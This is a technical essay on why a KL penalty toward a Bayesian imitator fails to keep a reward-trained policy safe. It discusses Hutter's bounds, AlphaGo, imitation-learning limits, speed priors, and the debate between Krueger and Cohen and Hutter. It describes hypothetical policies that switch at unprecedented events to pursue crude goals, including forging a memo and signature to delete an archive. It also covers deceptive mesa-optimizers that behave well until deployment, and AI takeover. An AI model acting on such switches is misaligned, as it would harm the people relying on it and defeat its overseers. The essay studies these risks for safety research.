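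A program can specify a power of two by its exponent alone, which here is a whole number close to n. Hutter bounds the complexity of a whole number n by about $\log_2 n + 2\log_2\log n$ bits, plus a constant. Without the constant, and with base-2 logarithms throughout, this is about 29 bits for a history with a million bits of surprise, 40 for a billion and 50 for a trillion. The term therefore grows roughly with the logarithm of the history's length, and the guaranteed probability falls slightly faster than in inverse proportion to the length.

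Choosing the target more cleverly usually doesn't avoid this. Any number within a factor of two of $V^*\xi(h)$ determines n almost exactly, and Hutter notes that for most n the complexity is at least $\log_2 n$. Exceptions include $2^{20}$, which is about a million but takes very little code to describe.

Cohen and colleagues say that the only effect of more training data is to make unprecedented events more complex. On this calculation, the history term also grows, though slowly. Increasing the history from a million bits to a trillion adds about 22 bits, or 15 nats, to the term.

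A different stopping rule might remove the term. Instead of searching until it passes a target, s′ could run the optimiser for a fixed number of steps c that is enormous but easy to describe, such as $2^{2^{100}}$. The added length would then be K(E) + K(U) + K(c) plus a constant, which does not depend on the history.

Limiting the optimiser to c steps weakens the guarantee. The minimum probability now applies to whatever policy the optimiser has found by then, which may fall short of the target. Some finite c is enough for any single history, but we don't know how fast the optimiser approaches $V^*$, so we can't name one limit that is enough for all histories. This probably matters little in practice. No physical machine could run for $2^{2^{100}}$ steps, so no real training process will produce a policy that takes longer to find. The history term seems to come mainly from guaranteeing near-optimal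 value in every case, and a real optimiser can be dangerous without that guarantee.

### Drawing actions and choosing them

Suppose an imitator that only draws its actions at random met one unprecedented situation every second, and each gave it a $2^{-30}$ chance of starting on a particular course of action. It would do so about once every 34 years on average. If the chance were $2^{-100}$, the average wait would be about $4\times10^{22}$ years.

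When a process selects among actions under a KL penalty, the penalty on an action grows only logarithmically as the imitator's probability for that action falls. An action a thousand times less likely has a penalty 6.9 nats larger, which a moderate increase in reward can offset.

A Go program has played a move that an imitator of humans would almost never choose. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Google, which owned DeepMind, reported after the match that "based on our data" AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. The figure presumably came from a network trained to predict human moves, although Google didn't explain it.

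Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, describe how the program worked in an earlier version, which had beaten the European champion Fan Hui the previous October. They trained one network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the move the human player chose, and it was right 57 per cent of the time. Before each real move, AlphaGo simulated many continuations of the game. At every step of a simulation it took the move with the highest sum of two numbers. The first was the average evaluation of the positions it had reached through that move. The second was a bonus proportional to

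$$\frac{P}{1+N},$$

where P is the imitating network's probability for the move and N the number of times the simulations have already tried it. At the end, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often.

If a favoured move has P = 0.5 and a strange one has P = 0.0001, the favoured move's bonus starts out 5,000 times larger, but after 4,999 visits it has fallen to the level of the strange move's. The imitator's low probability therefore only delays the strange move. After those visits, the choice between the two depends on their evaluations, and the simulations will keep returning to the strange move if it leads to better positions.

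Selection can also work through training, without search. Silver and colleagues copied the imitating network and trained the copy further by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for winning games against earlier versions of itself. The copy beat the original in more than 80 per cent of their games when both drew moves from their own probabilities.

Move 37 differs from the cases that worry Cohen and colleagues in two ways. First, a human could have played it. Lee's move 78 in the fourth game also had a 1 in 10,000 chance by Google's figures, and he played it and won. Second, DeepMind wanted to win, so a preference for inhuman moves that won was an improvement. When the reward is faulty, the same kind of selection favours inhuman actions that exploit the fault.

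The probability was also much higher. One in 10,000 is 13.3 bits, or 9.2 nats. A Go position has only about 250 legal moves, so a program can check every one. An optimiser that chooses among long courses of action can't try them all, so it has to find the improbable one by planning or by learning from partial successes. The optimiser in the theorem has unlimited computing time and will always find it, but a weak one may never find the policy that its budget allows.

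### Close to the imitator, far from the demonstrator

One might still hope that the imitator's accuracy would limit the damage. If the demonstrator and the trained policy are both close to the imitator, perhaps they must be close to each other. Distances on a map work this way, since two towns each within ten miles of a third can't be more than twenty miles apart.

KL divergence does not have this property, as Cohen and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 with a small example. Suppose the demonstrator never deletes the archive, while the imitator and the trained policy each delete it with probability 1 in 200. The demonstrator's divergence from the imitator is −ln 0.995, or about 0.005 nats, and the trained policy's divergence from the imitator is zero because the two are identical. But the trained policy's divergence from the demonstrator is infinite. It remains infinite for any smaller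 nonzero probability of deletion, even though the demonstrator's divergence from the imitator can be made as small as one likes.

The proposition is less alarming than the word "infinite" suggests, because even a negligible risk can make the divergence infinite. A policy that deletes the archive once in a trillion years is infinitely far from a clerk who would never delete it. The proposition shows only that two small divergences don't guarantee that the third is small. Theorem 1 is more serious because its policy abandons human behaviour completely, yet its divergence from the imitator is still at most Δ.

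Replacing the KL limit with a limit on total variation distance would not help. This distance adds up the differences between two policies' probabilities instead of averaging the logarithm of their ratio. A limit on it lets the trained policy move a fixed amount of probability to any action, even one to which the reference gives zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that the trained policy then gives more probability than the reference does only to actions that maximise the faulty utility, even if the reference is the demonstrator's true policy. With that reference, a KL limit would at least keep the probability of any action the demonstrator never takes at zero.

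## Why more training data does not remove it

With enough data, a Bayesian imitator's predictions become almost perfect if the demonstrator's true policy is among its hypotheses. But it can still make large errors when something happens for the first time, so it may still give weight to actions the demonstrator would never take.

### What convergence guarantees

Hutter's limit of $\ln(1/w)$ on the mixture's total error, where $w$ is the prior weight of a deterministic demonstrator's true policy, has a short proof. Let $e_t$ be the probability on wrong actions at step $t$. Each step multiplies the probability that the mixture has given to the whole record by $1-e_t$. That product can never fall below $w$, because the true policy alone contributes $w$ to it. Therefore

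$$\sum_t e_t\;\le\;\sum_t -\ln(1-e_t)\;\le\;\ln\frac{1}{w}.$$

The imitator's errors form an infinite series with a finite total, so they must tend to zero, and the imitator converges. When the demonstrator acts partly at random, the same bound applies to the expected total, and Hutter shows that it holds for several measures of error.

The limit can be very loose. For a person whose shortest program takes a million bits, the limit of 693,000 allows 69 million occasions on which the imitator puts more than 1 per cent probability on wrong actions. A clerk who answered a hundred letters every day would take about 1,900 years to answer that many.

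This is a worst case, and Hutter also has a sharper bound for the errors still to come after $n$ observations. Up to a constant, it is

$$\big[K(\mu\mid h)+K(n)\big]\ln 2,$$

where $K(\mu\mid h)$ is the length of the shortest program for the true policy $\mu$ when the program can consult the history $h$. He gives the example of a sequence that repeats one picture forever. The picture takes a million bits to describe, but after it has appeared once, a program can simply copy it, and only a few errors remain.

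The clerk's thousand letters provide many of the bits needed to predict his next letter. They provide few or none of the bits needed to predict what he does when the flood alarm sounds, unless his conduct in a flood follows from his conduct at his desk. The missing bits still count toward $K(\mu\mid h)$, so the bound still allows errors for them. Rathmanner and Hutter note that a long, simple sequence may suddenly become complex, and that the bound allows for this.

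Hutter writes that, for a fixed number of observations, these totals offer "no guarantee on the next instance". The imitator can therefore still assign a 1 per cent probability to a walkout if the alarm first sounds after thirty years.

The total does limit how often this can happen. With $w = 0.9$, it allows only ten errors of 1 per cent, so an imitator's doubt at new events must eventually fall below 1 per cent.

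The guarantee also covers only histories that the demonstrator generates. Once a machine chooses the actions, it may do something the demonstrator would never do, and the guarantee doesn't cover what follows. An imitator that samples its actions from the mixture will seldom do this, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning to seek reward doesn't sample from the mixture and may do it as soon as doing so increases its reward.

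### Using up the simple events

More demonstrations eliminate switching hypotheses, but only those whose triggering events have occurred. After the first flood alarm, for example, the record includes the clerk's reaction, so every hypothesis that switches at the first alarm has been tested.

As training data grows, the events that are still unprecedented tend to take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues ask readers to compare the simplest unprecedented event of their last month with the simplest one from their second month of life. A baby's first snowfall is easy to describe, but events that are new to an adult are usually more specific. The longer descriptions raise $K(E)$ in Theorem 1, and each extra bit halves the guaranteed probability of the switch.

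There are so many simple events that many of them will not have happened when the demonstrations end. Up to a million events can have descriptions of 20 bits or fewer, and up to a billion can have descriptions of 30 bits or fewer.

Cohen and colleagues show in Proposition 2 that, in any environment, the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly over time than every computable function that tends to infinity, such as the logarithm or the logarithm of the logarithm.

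The proof uses events of the form "step $T$ is reached", where a step is one action and one observation. Each such event happens exactly once, and describing it takes as many bits as describing $T$, give or take a constant. The question is then how short a program can be and still output some number larger than the current step. The answer comes from a theorem that Zvonkin and Levin published in 1970.

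To see the idea behind the theorem, take any computable function $f$ that never decreases and grows without limit, however slowly, and suppose its current value is a whole number $k$. Then "the first step at which $f$ exceeds $k$" describes a future step. The description contains a program for $f$, which has a fixed length, and the number $k$, which takes only a little more than $\log_2 k$ bits. So once $k$ is large enough, some future step can always be described in far fewer than $k$ bits.

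### Round numbers

Step 1,048,576 is $2^{20}$, so a program can specify it by giving the exponent. The table uses Hutter's upper bound on the complexity of whole numbers, without the constant. The lower figures for typical numbers come from his result that most numbers $n$ need at least $\log_2 n$ bits.

| Step | How a program can name it | Bits, without the constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10 to the power 6 | 5 |
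| 1,048,576 | 2 to the power 20 | 8.5 |
| a typical seven-digit number | digit by digit | between 20 and 32 |
| 1,073,741,824 | 2 to the power 30 | 9.5 |
| a typical ten-digit number | digit by digit | between 30 and 43 |
| about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ | 2 to the power 60 | 11 |

A history always reaches a power of two before it has doubled in length. For a policy that can wait that long, lengthening the history a thousandfold, from $2^{20}$ steps to $2^{30}$, makes the next suitable event only about one bit (0.7 nats) more complex. Lengthening it another billionfold adds about 1.5 bits. These figures aren't in the paper, but they fit its conclusion that a developer can safely loosen the KL limit only extremely slowly as the training data grows.

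The wait for the event may be a serious obstacle, though. Proposition 2 doesn't limit how far ahead the event lies, and some numbers with very short descriptions are extremely large. Theorem 1 scores a policy on histories that end at a final time $m$, so an event after $m$ can't help the policy. At one step per second, a history reaches $2^{30}$ steps after 34 years, and the next power of two is another 34 years away.

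A policy can shorten the wait by using numbers that are less round. If a program specifies ten binary digits after the leading one and sets the rest to zero, a suitable number comes up within about a thousandth of the time elapsed so far, which is twelve days in this example. Specifying those digits takes roughly ten extra bits, or seven nats, which is a large share of either KL limit in Cohen and colleagues' language-model experiment.

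### The chance of a surprise at step n

Hutter also calculated the probability the universal predictor gives to a surprise at a particular step. Suppose it has seen only ones, each standing for an answered letter. The probability of a zero at step $n$ is $2^{-K(n)}$, to within a constant factor. For most $n$ this is below $1/n$, so confidence in the pattern grows quickly. But the probability jumps whenever $n$ is easy to describe.

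If the constants are about equal, the figures in the table imply that a zero at step 1,048,576 is thousands of times, perhaps a million times, more likely than a zero at a typical step of about the same size, but still unlikely. Rathmanner and Hutter compare a zero after 1,000,000 ones with a zero after 982,093 ones, and call even the first "almost negligible". Hutter admits that the jumps look odd, but points out that engineers anticipated major software failures for 1 January 2000 and that the number of cells in an early human embryo follows the powers of two.

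Hutter's proof of the lower limit resembles the later proof of Theorem 1. He modifies every program that prints the record so far to print something else at step $n$, which adds about $K(n)$ bits to the program's length. A surprise at step $n$ therefore has a probability of at least about $2^{-K(n)}$ after any record, even a flawless one.

The upper limit on the probability of a surprise, about $2^{2L-K(n)}$, is much less general than the lower limit. Here $L$ is the length of the shortest program that prints the record. $L$ is tiny for a string of ones, but it could be millions of bits for a record of a person's actions. The upper limit would then be far above 1 and rule out nothing, although the lower limit would still hold.

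The jumps also require the predictor to have the exact step number. If that number is accurate only to within a thousand, the predictor has to average over the possible values, and an isolated jump shrinks by a factor of about a thousand. Hutter mentions this for ravens, since no ornithologist knows exactly how many ravens people have seen. In Cohen and colleagues' setting, the imitator's input is the whole history, so it can count the steps. A language model trained on separate documents has no such count, although many of the documents carry dates.

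### Whether a step number is really a new situation

Proposition 2 doesn't require anything on the clerk's desk to change at step $T$. It holds even if the same letter arrives forever, so we can't use it to infer how often the world produces floods, wars or new machines. The proof doesn't rely on the unfamiliar conditions that self-driving cars keep meeting, which are evidence about roads.

This makes no difference to the safety problem for an imitator with the universal prior. A policy under a KL limit only needs a cue at which some of the imitator's hypotheses also switch behavior, and a step number works as well for this as an event like a flood.

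The proposition is less informative about imitators with other priors. Real clerks don't change their behavior because they have reached their 1,048,576th letter. A prior that gave such switches almost no weight would probably predict clerks better, and it would block this particular route. The designer would have to cover switches triggered by any count, not just the step counter. The trigger could be the thousandth letter from one sender, or even a count of new events. "Something new has happened" is a simple event that can serve as a cue only until the first novelty, but "something new has happened for the hundredth time" remains available for much longer.

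A first flood is harder to exclude, because sensible people do act differently in a flood. How quickly the simple events of this kind all appear in a growing record depends on the world and on how varied the record is. The complexity of the simplest one yet to occur may well rise much faster than that of the simplest step number still to come. Proposition 2 sets an upper limit on the complexity of the simplest future event of any kind, so it doesn't settle how fast complexity rises for events like floods.

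### Older rules for things not yet seen

Statisticians have estimated the chance of unseen outcomes for two centuries, and their estimates fall as data accumulates. Laplace's rule of succession assumes that, before any trials, every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After $n$ successes in a row, the probability of failure on the next trial is then $1/(n+2)$. Hutter recounts that Laplace believed the sun had risen for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and so put the chance that it would not rise the next day at 1 in 1,826,215. For the clerk with 1,000 answered letters, the rule gives a 1 in 1,002 chance that he leaves the next one unanswered.

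Laplace's assumption implies about an even chance that the clerk will answer all of the next 1,000 letters, but no chance that he will answer every letter forever. Hutter shows that if half the prior goes to "he always answers" instead, the chance that the clerk leaves the next letter unanswered drops to $1/(n+2)^2$, about one in a million, and the chance that he answers forever rises to 99.9 per cent. Two reasonable priors can thus give chances of an unanswered next letter that differ by a factor of a thousand after the same perfect record, even with no alarm.

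Laplace's rule also requires a list of possible outcomes, and a deletion nobody has thought of isn't on it. In 1838, Augustus De Morgan proposed keeping one extra place on the list for something new. After $n$ observations with $t$ known kinds of outcome, his rule gives a new kind a probability of $1/(n+t+1)$. For the clerk, with one known kind of action, that probability is again 1 in 1,002, but it now covers every unlisted act.

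I. J. Good published another method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The Good–Turing method estimates the missing mass, the total probability of all unseen kinds, as the share of observations whose kind has appeared exactly once. If four of the clerk's 1,000 recorded actions were one-offs, such as mending a lamp, the estimated chance that his next action is of a new kind is about 0.4 per cent. If all 1,000 were answers to letters, the estimate is zero. In *Predicting the Unpredictable* (1992), Sandy Zabell gave De Morgan's rule a justification it had lacked. He treated the observations as sorted into kinds that nobody had named beforehand, and assumed that their order carries no information.

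Laplace's rule and the Good–Turing estimate also assume that the order of cases doesn't matter, so that the next case is like the earlier ones. That is reasonable for letter 1,001 on an ordinary day, but not for the first letter after a flood alarm. Applied to a million letters from days without an alarm, Laplace's rule would give a walkout at the first alarm a probability of about one in a million.

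One could instead apply the rule to first-time events. If the million letters include a hundred such events and no walkout, the chance of a walkout at the next one is 1 in 102. This is probably closer to how a sensible manager would think about the clerk. The doubt now falls with more data, but in proportion to the number of first-time events in the record, not the number of letters. The calculation also assumes that new events are alike in their chance of a walkout, which a prior with a separate exception for each event does not.

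### Situations missing from the demonstrations

Research on imitation learning has a more exact account of what missing situations cost. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, considered tasks with a finite number of states, $|S|$. Each attempt lasts $H$ steps and earns a total reward of up to $H$, and the learner sees $N$ complete demonstrations by an expert. They proved that for every learning method there is some task on which it falls short of the expert's average reward by at least

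$$\frac{|S|\,H^2}{N},$$

up to a constant factor. With 1,000 states, 100 steps and a million demonstrations, this is 10 points out of a possible 100. With ten million demonstrations, it is 1 point.

The loss comes from states that the learner never visited. It knows neither what the expert would do there nor where each action would lead, so it has to act arbitrarily. In the worst case, a wrong action ruins the rest of the attempt. The loss therefore grows with the square of $H$, because the learner has $H$ chances to go wrong and can lose up to $H$ points each time. The limit holds even if the expert is deterministic, and even if the learner may act in the task for $N$ attempts and ask the expert about each state it reaches. A learner that already knows where every action leads can do better, using a method from Rajaraman and colleagues that loses at most about $|S|H^{3/2}/N$, or 1 point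 in the example with a million demonstrations.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the square is often avoidable. From a finite set $\Pi$ of policies that includes the expert's, their learner chooses the one that gives the demonstrations the highest probability. If the expert is deterministic and one rule covers all the steps, the shortfall is at most about $H\ln|\Pi|/N$. The square returns if each step has a separate rule, because the learner can't apply what it learns at one step to another. It can also return when the expert acts partly at random, as people do.

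In all these results, more demonstrations reduce the loss towards zero. But this loss is an average over repeated attempts at one task, so a situation that comes up once in a million attempts adds at most a millionth of $H$ to it, however badly the learner behaves.

When all candidates have equal prior weight, $\ln|\Pi|$ equals Hutter's $\ln(1/w)$. If we add, for each candidate, a version that switches at the flood alarm, the set doubles and $\ln|\Pi|$ rises by 0.69. This barely changes the guarantee, because floods have little effect on the average.

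Cohen and colleagues' setting differs because it has one long history instead of repeated attempts, so the exact same situation never recurs. It also lets the trained policy wait for a rare event and act on it, so how often the demonstrator would meet that event is a poor guide to how much it matters.

### Choosing the demonstrations

Instead of just collecting more data, a developer could collect demonstrations of the situations that matter. For example, the developer could sound the flood alarm as a drill and record what the clerk does. This would rule out every hypothesis that gave his reaction zero probability, and the first alarm would no longer be a future event. But the first alarm at night and the first alarm with water on the floor would still be in the future. Covering every event that can be described in up to 20 bits might take as many as a million drills.

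Some events cannot be staged for training, because no demonstration can show the clerk at work after the imitator has replaced him. If the observations reveal the change, for instance by showing nobody at the desk, then the takeover is a new event at deployment, however much data the developer collected beforehand.

The developer could also demonstrate refusals, for example by adding 10,000 records in which someone asks the clerk to delete the archive and he declines. These records nearly rule out the hypothesis that he complies once in a thousand requests, but the hypothesis that he declines until the first flood alarm and then deletes the archive loses no weight. Refusals in varied and unusual circumstances help more, because each new circumstance tests the hypotheses in which he starts complying there.

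Examples of refusal might even do harm, though this is speculative. A program that predicts refusals well needs some way of recognising requests to delete the archive. A switching version of that program could reuse the recognition code instead of describing deletion from scratch. If this saved 20 bits, the switch's guaranteed share of the original program's weight would be about a million times larger.

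Invented scenarios are easier to produce than drills. A writer could describe thousands of emergencies, and the clerk could write down his response to each. A scenario works as well as a drill if it gives the imitator exactly the observations that a real flood would. A written description usually doesn't, so the imitator can distinguish described floods from real ones. The hypothesis "he behaves sensibly in described floods and deletes the archive in real ones" then fits all his answers. It has a lower prior weight than the hypothesis that he behaves sensibly in both, because it needs a few extra bits to separate the two cases, but no number of further written scenarios will reduce its relative weight.

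The developer could also ask people what they would do, and one answer can cover many events. If the clerk says he would never delete the archive under any circumstances, this counts against every hypothesis on which he is honest, knows himself well and would delete it in some emergency, but not against hypotheses on which he would act differently from what he says. People misjudge how they will behave in emergencies, so a good imitator has to allow for that.

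The imitator can learn how well the clerk's words predict his actions by observing both. But the hypotheses "he does what he says" and "he does what he says, except in a flood" fit its observations equally well until there is a flood. To tell them apart, the imitator has to see what the clerk does when the alarm sounds, which means leaving the decision to him then.

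## Which unseen actions receive the weight

An imitator with the universal prior divides its leftover probability unevenly among the things a person has never done. Almost all of them get very little, because any rule that singles one out is long, but the few that a short rule produces get far more.

Suppose human text carries about 2 bits of surprise per token. A good predictor then typically gives the token a person actually writes a probability of about a quarter, so one particular reply of 100 tokens, typical of what people write, has a probability of about $2^{-200}$. The rule "say nothing from now on" allows only one continuation, which gets all the rule's weight. If the switch to silence adds 30 bits to a program, the imitator has to give permanent silence a probability of at least $2^{-30}$, which is about $10^{51}$ times the probability of the reply.

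The table extends the comparison to other lengths. Its last column assumes that the rule "pick every token at random" also takes 30 bits and that the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, as in the language-model experiment by Cohen and colleagues.

| Tokens | One particular human reply | Silence throughout, at least | One particular string of random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $2^{-10}$ | $2^{-30}$ | $2^{-105}$ |
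| 15 | $2^{-30}$ | $2^{-30}$ | $2^{-254}$ |
| 100 | $2^{-200}$ | $2^{-30}$ | $2^{-1{,}527}$ |
| 1,000 | $2^{-2{,}000}$ | $2^{-30}$ | $2^{-14{,}996}$ |

Human replies as a group are still far more likely than silence. The roughly $10^{60}$ plausible replies of 100 tokens together hold nearly all the probability, so an imitator that only samples will nearly always write like a person. Gibberish as a group is about as likely as silence, but that probability is spread over more than $10^{450}$ strings.

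Because of this unevenness, a KL penalty can be larger for sensible replies than for permanent silence. A trained policy that recited one particular sensible reply of 100 tokens would incur a penalty of about 139 nats, while one that fell silent forever would incur at most 20.8. A more realistic policy would choose each reply from the best 0.1% of replies, at 6.9 nats per reply. Its total penalty would exceed the penalty for permanent silence by the fourth reply.

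Good behaviour doesn't always take more bits to specify, though. A program that predicts people well probably distinguishes good writers from bad ones already, so adding "from now on he writes like the best writers" might take few bits. The penalty for excellent replies would then also level off.

### Constant output and misplaced habits

Very short rules can produce silence, one word repeated forever or the same button pressed at every step. The rule "repeat the last token" is especially short because it doesn't have to specify which token. Specifying one token out of 32,000 takes about 15 more bits. The policy that Cohen and colleagues trained settled on silence. The harm from constant output depends on the job, ranging from inconvenience when a clerk stops answering letters to possible deaths when an operator stops answering flood alarms.

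An imitator may also give weight to a familiar response in a setting where no human would use it. For example, the clerk might answer an evacuation order with "Thank you for your letter, we will reply within five working days". A program can copy this sentence from the history instead of spelling it out. If the history holds a million replies, about 20 bits can identify any one of them, whatever its length. A 100-token reply that would take 200 bits to compose therefore takes only about 20 to copy, plus the bits needed to describe the switch.

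A program can carry a habit into the wrong situation without containing a switch. For example, "he answers every letter" is shorter than "he answers every letter unless the building is flooding", and both fit a record without floods. If sensible people leave a flooding building, the shorter rule is wrong, but the imitator may still give it most of the weight. The same preference for short programs that gives weight to silence therefore often makes carrying on as usual the most likely mistake.

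Fiction is another source of ready-made behaviour. In a 2022 story about an AI that takes over the world, Gwern Branwen suggests that a text imitator might treat its own recent output as the start of such a story and continue it. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply that this would rarely happen unless somebody set it up, because "humans on Earth wrote this" is the better explanation of the data. They add that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so an imitation of that author would describe a takeover without giving a workable plan. The reply is convincing about takeovers, but less so about smaller harms. Any author can write a scene in which a machine deletes an archive, and if the imitator's output goes to a real terminal, writing the command could delete a real archive.

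### Goals that take little code to state

Silence and copying are simple to describe and to carry out. A program that searches for the best way to reach a goal can be nearly as simple to describe, but its behaviour may be extremely elaborate. For example, a chess program can contain the rules and instructions to try every possible continuation and choose the move with the best guaranteed result. It would fit on a few pages and, with enough time, play perfectly. Nobody could write down all its moves, and no human would have thought of many of them.

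The search in the proof of Theorem 1 works in much the same way. If its goal is to free disk space, it might find a plan that involves a false memo to the supervisor, a forged signature and a carefully timed deletion. Listing these steps in a program might take thousands of bits, but the program in the proof needs only the search and the goal.

Cohen and colleagues point out that if the agent observes the rewards, then "add up the rewards" is an extremely short goal. If instead a separate neural network scores the text and the imitator never sees the scores, a program for that goal would probably need the scoring network's parameters or some way to reconstruct them, which could take millions of bits. The policy might still end up with some cruder goal or habit that happens to score well.

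A simplicity prior also favours crude goals over considerate ones. "As much free disk space as possible" takes one line of code, while "keep the office running the way its staff would want" would take far more if a program had to define it from scratch. But a program that predicts the clerk already contains a lot of information about what he wants. A switch to "find the plan he would approve of most" could reuse that information, so the difference in length may be much smaller than it first appears.

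### If slow programs got less weight

The search programs are short but very slow, and the universal prior does not penalize programs for running slowly. With ten possible actions at each step, a 20-step plan has $10^{20}$ possible sequences, and examining them all at a billion per second would take more than 3,000 years.

A designer could exclude every program that runs longer than some limit. This would remove exhaustive search over long plans from the class but leave silence unaffected. A gentler option is a speed prior, which lowers the weight of slow programs without excluding them. *Epistemic states as a potential benign prior*, an essay on choosing priors for AI, mentions a version based on Leonid Levin's search method, in which the penalty is the logarithm of the running time. Each doubling of the running time then lowers the weight as much as one extra bit of code does.

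With this penalty, examining $10^{20}$ sequences adds about 66 bits, which is about what it takes to write out one sequence of 20 actions, each a choice among ten. Exhaustive search therefore no longer specifies a fixed plan in fewer bits than writing it out. Search keeps some advantage when the plan has to respond to events, because a written list would need an entry for every combination of events.

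Clever planning is much faster than trying everything, and a good imitator of people already contains some of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that anything able to simulate human planning contains the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter accept this, but reply that the imitator only needs to plan as humans do, fairly well and a bit lazily. They also note that a planning routine only outputs a plan, which has no effect unless another part of the system carries it out.

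A switching hypothesis can supply this missing connection. It runs the routine that predicts the clerk's planning, replaces the clerk's goals with the goal of free disk space, and predicts that the clerk will carry out the resulting plan. This adds some code but hardly any running time. A speed prior would therefore take weight away from superhuman plans but leave it on plans that pursue a strange goal with ordinary human cunning. Such plans could delete an archive, though they probably couldn't do many of the things that worry people most.

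### Krueger's argument about human planning

In January 2019, David Krueger suggested in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that an imitator might learn dangerous planning without any switch. He argued that a flexible model with a preference for simplicity should come to approximate the process behind human decisions, which involves planning, but is unlikely to learn exactly the right process. For example, a person might plan only so far ahead, or want only so much of something, and an AI might infer the same planning without the limit.

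Krueger noted that the approximation might be good enough to be harmless, that designers might restrict the model to rule out planning-like solutions, and that he was very uncertain how much the issue mattered. Cohen and Hutter state the argument more strongly, saying that "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would". They argue that because some recorded actions are most simply described as optimal, the imitator acts optimally in similar settings, which usually means taking control of humanity to make sure of X.

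Their main objection is that the record contradicts this description, since no human has ever planned optimally in that sense. Even very thorough human work, such as making ever smaller computer chips, looks nothing like taking over the world as a precaution. They think the argument relies on two incompatible ideas of competence. While the imitator is learning, competence means sensible, high-quality work like that in the data, but when it acts, competence means seizing every available resource, which is unlike the data.

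A rough calculation suggests that enough human data can outweigh the initial advantage an optimal planner gets from being simpler to describe than a human-like one. Suppose a description of human limits takes a million bits, so that the optimal planner starts with $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ times the weight of the human-like one. Suppose the optimal planner also makes occasional slips, so no single human action rules it out, but it gives each recorded action half the probability the human-like planner does. Each action then cancels one bit of the advantage, so a million actions cancel all of it, and language models train on trillions of tokens.

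The calculation fails for limits that never affected anything in the record. Suppose the clerk never looks more than ten years ahead, but would have written the same letters without this limit. A program might need 20 bits to store the limit and apply it. A program that leaves it out fits the record just as well and is 20 bits shorter, so it has about a million times the weight. A switching hypothesis, by contrast, loses weight because it has to add code.

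How often a shorter program can omit a human limit depends on how those limits work. If people are planners with a few adjustable settings, the program might omit one, but if their short-sightedness comes from the way the whole brain works, there is no separate line of code to leave out. Most limits on ambition show up in ordinary life, as Cohen and Hutter's objection implies, because people constantly pass up chances to gain money or influence. The limits that don't show up are those that would matter only in a position no human has held.

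This also weakens Cohen and Hutter's opening argument. They say that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, that very few humans with such control would accept human extinction, and that an imitator that did both would be an extremely poor imitation. That may be true, but nobody has demonstrated what people do with total control, so the imitator would have to infer it from what people have said and done with much less power.

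### How the two papers fit together

Krueger might answer that an imitator could learn optimal behaviour only in settings where all the recorded actions happen to have been optimal. Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to model all of its data. A model that attributed the actions to humans in most contexts, but to optimal planning for goals X, Y and Z in special contexts A, B and C, would be, in their words, "a curiously cumbersome model of the whole dataset".

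That cumbersome model is very close to the switching hypothesis in Theorem 1, which follows a human until event E and then pursues utility function U as well as possible. Cohen and Hutter also wrote the 2024 paper containing Theorem 1, with two co-authors. The four claim that imitators should be "especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviors" in novel settings, and they count nearly optimal policies among the simple ones. A preprint of the paper on imitation was public by April 2024, when Vasco Grilo posted a link to it. The paper with Theorem 1 followed later that year, and *AI Magazine* published the paper on imitation in November 2025.

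The two claims are compatible. In Bayesian terms, a "cumbersome" hypothesis needs extra code, so it has less weight than the hypothesis that a human chooses every action. Cohen and Hutter's argument requires the simpler hypothesis to have nearly all the weight, because their imitator acts by sampling. The argument in the 2024 paper requires only that the cumbersome hypothesis keep some weight, because a policy trained for reward can look for the exception it describes.

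They also have different contexts in mind. The imitator has seen Cohen and Hutter's contexts A, B and C, so there is data that could show an exception to be false. The event in Theorem 1 has never happened, so there is no such data for it. Cohen and Hutter ask how an AI could be smart enough to take over the world but unable to tell human planning from optimal planning. It can tell them apart wherever the two have led to different actions. In a new situation it has no human actions to compare, however intelligent it is.

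The same reading applies to their answer to *Risks from Learned Optimization*. That 2019 paper, by Evan Hubinger and co-authors, describes a trained system containing an agent that behaves well until deployment. Cohen and Hutter say that during training the agent only has to approve the output of the part that imitates humans, and "a rock could do that". A simplicity prior should therefore give more weight to the same system with a constant "yes" in place of the agent. If the constant makes the description 50 bits shorter, the version with the agent still has $2^{-50}$ times the weight of the simpler one. They add that in a neural network, training would gradually overwrite the agent's parameters. If so, this could remove the agent altogether, but they hold this point less firmly because it depends on the network's architecture.

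Neither paper shows that the weight on dangerous exceptions is small enough for sampling to be safe. Theorem 1 gives a lower bound on the weight, and Cohen and Hutter give reasons for thinking it is low without estimating it. Sampling also exposes an imitator to the combined weight of all harmful exceptions, whereas a trained policy pursues only one. If a thousand equally simple goals each had a weight of $2^{-40}$, their combined weight would be about $2^{-30}$.

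The two conclusions are slightly in tension. Suppose a KL limit of 20 nats, the larger of those in Cohen and colleagues' experiment, is just loose enough to allow some dangerous policy after a new event. The imitator must then give that course of action a probability of at least $e^{-20}$, or about 1 in 485 million. This is a tiny risk for one imitator, but if a million copies each met such an event once a day, one would start on that course about every 16 months. If the probability were $2^{-100}$, sampling would be safe for practical purposes, but the bound on the KL divergence would rise to 69 nats and Theorem 1 would no longer show that a 20-nat limit fails.

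Plain imitation can be quite safe while a policy trained from the same imitator is dangerous, provided the weight on unseen actions is neither very small nor very large. Cohen and Hutter make a similar distinction when they advise regulators to treat imitators differently from agents that plan over the long term, because developers train those agents to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. The 2024 paper implies that a KL penalty towards an imitator isn't enough to make such an agent safe.

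### Agents inside a hypothesis

In all these cases, the exception is written directly into the program. In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano described a stranger possibility, in which a program contains intelligent beings who decide when to make an exception.

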